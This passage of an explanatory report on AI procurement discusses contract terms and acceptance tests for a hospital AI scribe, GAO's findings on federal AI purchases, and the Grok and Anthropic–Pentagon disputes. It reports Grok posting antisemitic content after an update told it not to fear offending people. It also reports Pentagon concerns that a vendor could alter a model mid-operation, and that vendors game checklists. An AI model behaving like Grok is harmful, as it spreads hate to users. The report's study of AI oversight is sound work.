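| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing a model, its standing instructions or a feature. The hospital can keep the old version until the new one passes the test. Urgent security fixes can go in at once. |
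| Audit rights | The hospital can keep recordings of sampled visits for 60 days with patients' consent, repeat the test at any time and share the results with other hospitals. |
| Incident duties | When the vendor learns of a serious error pattern at any customer, it tells the hospital within three working days and lists the notes that may be affected. |
| Exit | After two failed tests in a year, the hospital can leave without a fee. The vendor hands over all notes in a usable format and keeps the service running for 90 days. |

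The acceptance test is the contract's main safeguard. A scribe that puts a serious invented finding in 3% of its notes would pass about 2% of the time, and one that does so in 0.5% of notes would pass about 93% of the time. The result is less certain for rates in between. At 1%, a scribe would pass about 65% of the time. A larger sample would separate good products from mediocre ones more reliably, but reviewing 300 notes at 15 minutes each already takes 75 hours of clinicians' time.

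The limits are minimum standards, which Ontario's scoring lacked, and the hospital runs the recordings itself, which Ontario left to the vendors.

The notice term must define "change" broadly. In the Tessa case, the charity and the vendor disagreed about whether their contract already covered adding generative AI to an eating disorders chatbot. The contract includes an incident term because the vendor can hear about errors from all its customers.

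### Fact sheets and checklists in practice

Public agencies have already drafted terms like these. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local agencies led by the city of San José, released a fact sheet and standard contract clauses in March 2024, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article arguing that local governments were pioneering responsible AI purchasing. (One of the article's writers worked for San José on AI.) The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* requires vendors to explain what the system does, which field it is meant for and how they trained it. They must also describe every option and the default settings for any feature users can configure. The vendor of a scribe that fills in a normal chest examination by default would have to disclose that, if the vendor thought of it as a setting.

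The contract clauses cover eleven subjects, including performance, bias, notice, incident response, monitoring and auditing. According to slides from the GovAI Coalition, the clauses are meant to give agencies "more teeth" on AI and complement the cybersecurity and privacy terms they already use.

There is much less evidence on whether the documents work. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, a qualitative study of the coalition's fact sheet, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) observe that governments increasingly rely on such documents although little research exists on how vendors produce them or how buyers use them. Because vendors fill in the form while trying to win a sale, they may treat it as marketing. An answer such as "tested extensively by clinicians" may be true but give the hospital no information about how often the notes are wrong.

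In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined two checklists, from the Canadian government and the World Economic Forum, and talked to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard machine learning lab to look for ways a vendor could follow the wording of the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. The lab found many ways, mostly by reading requirements narrowly. A vendor could avoid explaining a model by calling it too complex, although for many medical uses a simple model is just as accurate. It could also answer a question about training data by giving patients' age, sex and race but omitting how many had weak immune systems.

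Equal accuracy across groups can also mislead a buyer. Zick and colleagues imagine software that predicts reoffending and is wrong equally often about Black and White defendants. If its errors rate Black defendants as dangerous and White defendants as safe, the equal error rates hide discrimination. A scribe could make errors in 4% of the notes for each of two patient groups, but misspell names in one group's notes and invent findings in the other's.

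Zick and colleagues conclude that a checklist can remind an expert what to check but can't replace the expert. Some governments had set up expert units to help agencies, but officials said it was hard to get agencies to ask for that help. An official in charge of AI purchasing said the most common question was whether a system was risky enough to need a review.

The checklists also had gaps in coverage. In-house developers built most of Brazil's government AI, so a purchasing checklist never applied to it. The same gap can occur in a health system, as with VA GPT, which VA built for itself. Both checklists also recommended monitoring after purchase but gave no schedule or measure, even though monitoring is where a vendor would most need numerical requirements.

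### What federal buyers learned

In two purchases that GAO examined, officials had less control over vendors because the contracts lacked such terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. As a result, officials couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements because the Pentagon wanted the technology quickly. Officials found they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance requirements to later contracts.

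FEMA had another AI system that estimated damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials noticed that it had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, and expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document any of this. FEMA then kept using the vendor for another 12 months, and other FEMA staff could use the same contract without learning about the problem. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both systems, but GAO does not say why.

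Officials at all five agencies that GAO studied reported trouble finding technical experts, writing requirements and testing AI. At VA, a team buying software to help assess benefits claims struggled to decide how to score the bids because it had too few technical staff. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards, said that well-defined universal tests for AI do not exist yet. The lack of such tests is a bigger obstacle for buyers of general-purpose chat tools than for a hospital buying an AI scribe, because the hospital can check the scribe's notes against recordings.

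GAO recommended that four agencies require staff to record and share what they learn from AI purchases, and all four agreed. The remedy is modest, but none of the agencies' policies had required it. Officials said they'd had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

A year earlier, the White House had issued new purchasing guidance, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-22. It advises agencies to test AI in conditions close to real use before they buy it, and to describe the performance they want instead of the work they expect the vendor to do. According to GAO, agencies that run their own tests should use data the vendor can't see. Ontario did not fully manage this.

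Before buying, agencies must also identify the "reasonably foreseeable" uses of a system and judge whether any is likely to be high-impact. This is broader than the "intended use" that VA's leaders could cite to defend light safeguards for their chat tools. Clinicians who have a chat tool and a backlog of unwritten notes will foreseeably use the tool to help write them.

M-25-22 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, or common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The second exception makes sense for grammar correction, but vendors keep adding more powerful features to ordinary office software, and an agency has to decide when AI has become a primary purpose of the product. Vought also wants a team with varied expertise to advise on each purchase, and suggests members from IT, privacy, law, budgeting, civil rights and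 several other fields. Patient safety is not named, so it would have to fall under "other areas as necessary".

We don't yet know whether the guidance works. It applies to purchases agencies advertised, and contracts they renewed, from about the end of September 2025, but the newest contract GAO analyzed dates from February 2025. The audit therefore describes the problems the guidance is supposed to solve. It also relies largely on what officials said and does not measure whether stricter terms led to fewer errors.

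### When the vendor says no

A vendor can refuse all six terms. Several of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied asked for performance data, didn't get it and bought the product anyway. Vendors have some reasonable objections. A scribe's accuracy depends partly on the microphone, the noise in the room and how clearly the doctor speaks, so a vendor may not want to guarantee a rate it only partly controls. Testing with fixed recordings largely answers this objection, because every version gets the same audio. Keeping an old version of the model running for each cautious customer also costs money, and the vendor will charge for it.

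A buyer's bargaining power depends heavily on its size. The Army could reject an expensive license because it was buying for a whole fleet of vehicles. A 25-bed hospital whose record vendor has just added an AI scribe can't credibly threaten to replace its record system over a notice clause.

Small buyers can test and buy together. If ten hospitals shared the acceptance test, each would need to read only 30 notes. They would learn about common errors, but not about errors specific to one hospital's patients. A shared contract gives small buyers better prices and saves months of work, but they may have to accept terms that somebody else negotiated for other purposes, as FEMA's planning project did. The tests and notice periods need to be in the shared contract from the start, because a hospital that joins later will probably have to accept it as written.

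### The government's purchase of Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had failed in public before the federal government bought it. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. On July 8 it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologized and said a faulty update had exposed the chatbot to extremist posts for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people. xAI said the underlying language model was not the cause.

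If that is right, a contract that fixed only the model version would not have prevented the failure. Under the scribe terms above, standing instructions are therefore part of the product.

Six days after Grok's Hitler posts, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They were "other transaction agreements", which fall outside most federal purchasing rules. GAO says such agreements can attract companies that rarely work with the government but risk reducing accountability and transparency. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award to xAI in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, citing Grok's antisemitic posts. Later that month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, made Grok available to federal agencies at 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

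These deals can be defended on the grounds that the government kept four competing suppliers and that a version of Grok for officials need not have the same instructions as the one on X. But neither the Pentagon nor GSA published test results for Grok with its announcement. GSA does test AI models for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, and uses the results to judge whether newer versions justify their higher prices. GAO describes those tests but gives no model's scores, and it names only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as vendors.

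A price of 42 cents weakens one of the main arguments for using procurement to control model behavior, because a buyer that pays so little has almost no payment to withhold if the product behaves badly. Its only real threat is to stop using the product.

The failures did not stop either purchase. In January 2026, while regulators abroad were investigating Grok for producing sexualized images of real people, Hegseth announced that it would go onto the Pentagon's networks. The failures had been in the news, so the buyer went ahead despite known errors, as Ontario did with its scribes.

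### Federal terms on "unbiased" models

Buyers can use their purchasing power for any aim, including a political one. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be neutral, which the order defines as not manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

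Supporters can point to a real failure mentioned in the order, in which an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them. A government office has good reason not to buy a model that misrepresents history. Critics reply that the order names one side's beliefs as the example of bias, so vendors may adjust their models to please the administration in office. A later administration could use the same clause with a different example.

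Neutrality is also harder to test than accuracy. Clinicians who review a recording can usually agree on whether the doctor examined the patient's chest, but voters may never agree on what counts as a neutral summary of affirmative action. The White House guidance of December 2025 relies mostly on documents, such as information about the model and its acceptable uses, and on a way for users to report bad answers. Even so, the removal charge is a stronger exit term than most AI buyers have. A hospital could attach the same charge to invented findings, which it can count.

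### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns a contract that limited what the buyer could do. Military users had access to special versions of Anthropic's Claude models under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

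On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label so the military could keep possible sources of sabotage out of sensitive systems.

The Pentagon's argument was partly about model behavior. In a March 2 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that AI models are highly vulnerable to manipulation, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases. Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. A commander does need to know beforehand that a tool will work, and a company that objects to some lawful orders is a less reliable supplier, whatever its reasons.

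Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company presented unrebutted evidence that it could not see the military's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. A deployed model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

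On that evidence, the Pentagon already had something like the strictest notice and acceptance terms in the table. Most scribe customers are in a weaker position, because the vendor runs the model on its own servers and can change it overnight. Michael's worry about a vendor altering a model during use applies more to an ordinary hospital than to the arrangement described in court.

Tests before deployment do not remove a vendor's influence, though. Anthropic trains every new version, and a test can miss rare behavior. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this argument applies to every large language model. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no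 riskier in this respect than its competitors, and said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She also noted that on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

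On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The law covers those who "manipulate" a system, which the court read as requiring no bad motive. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

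Both rulings stand for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

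CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warns that the appeals ruling creates uncertainty for every company that sells technology to the military. The ruling could also make fact sheets less useful. Buyers want vendors to say plainly which uses their models can't handle, but if enforcing such a limit can get a vendor excluded from military contracts, other vendors have a reason to leave those uses off their fact sheets. The Pentagon would presumably reply that a vendor can warn about a use without forbidding it.

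### Changes that no clause covers

A contract can require a test before launch, notice before an update, and a remedy when something goes wrong, but someone has to detect the problem before the remedy can apply. Suppose the scribe's rate of serious invented findings rises from 0.5% to 5% in its second year. The hospital has the right to repeat the 300-note test, and the scribe would almost certainly fail it at the new rate. But the vendor still gets its full fee if nobody runs the test.

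Some changes don't involve the vendor. Zick and colleagues give the example of a new guideline that lowers the age for cancer screening, so that software trained on older patients' scans starts to receive younger patients' scans. The error rate may change even though the software and the contract haven't. Similarly, a hospital that opens a children's clinic may start using its scribe with toddlers, who weren't included in the acceptance test. The vendor doesn't have to notify the hospital, because it hasn't changed anything.

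The contract can still help pay for checks. A hospital could hold back a tenth of each month's fee to pay an independent clinician to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, starting with the newest clinic.
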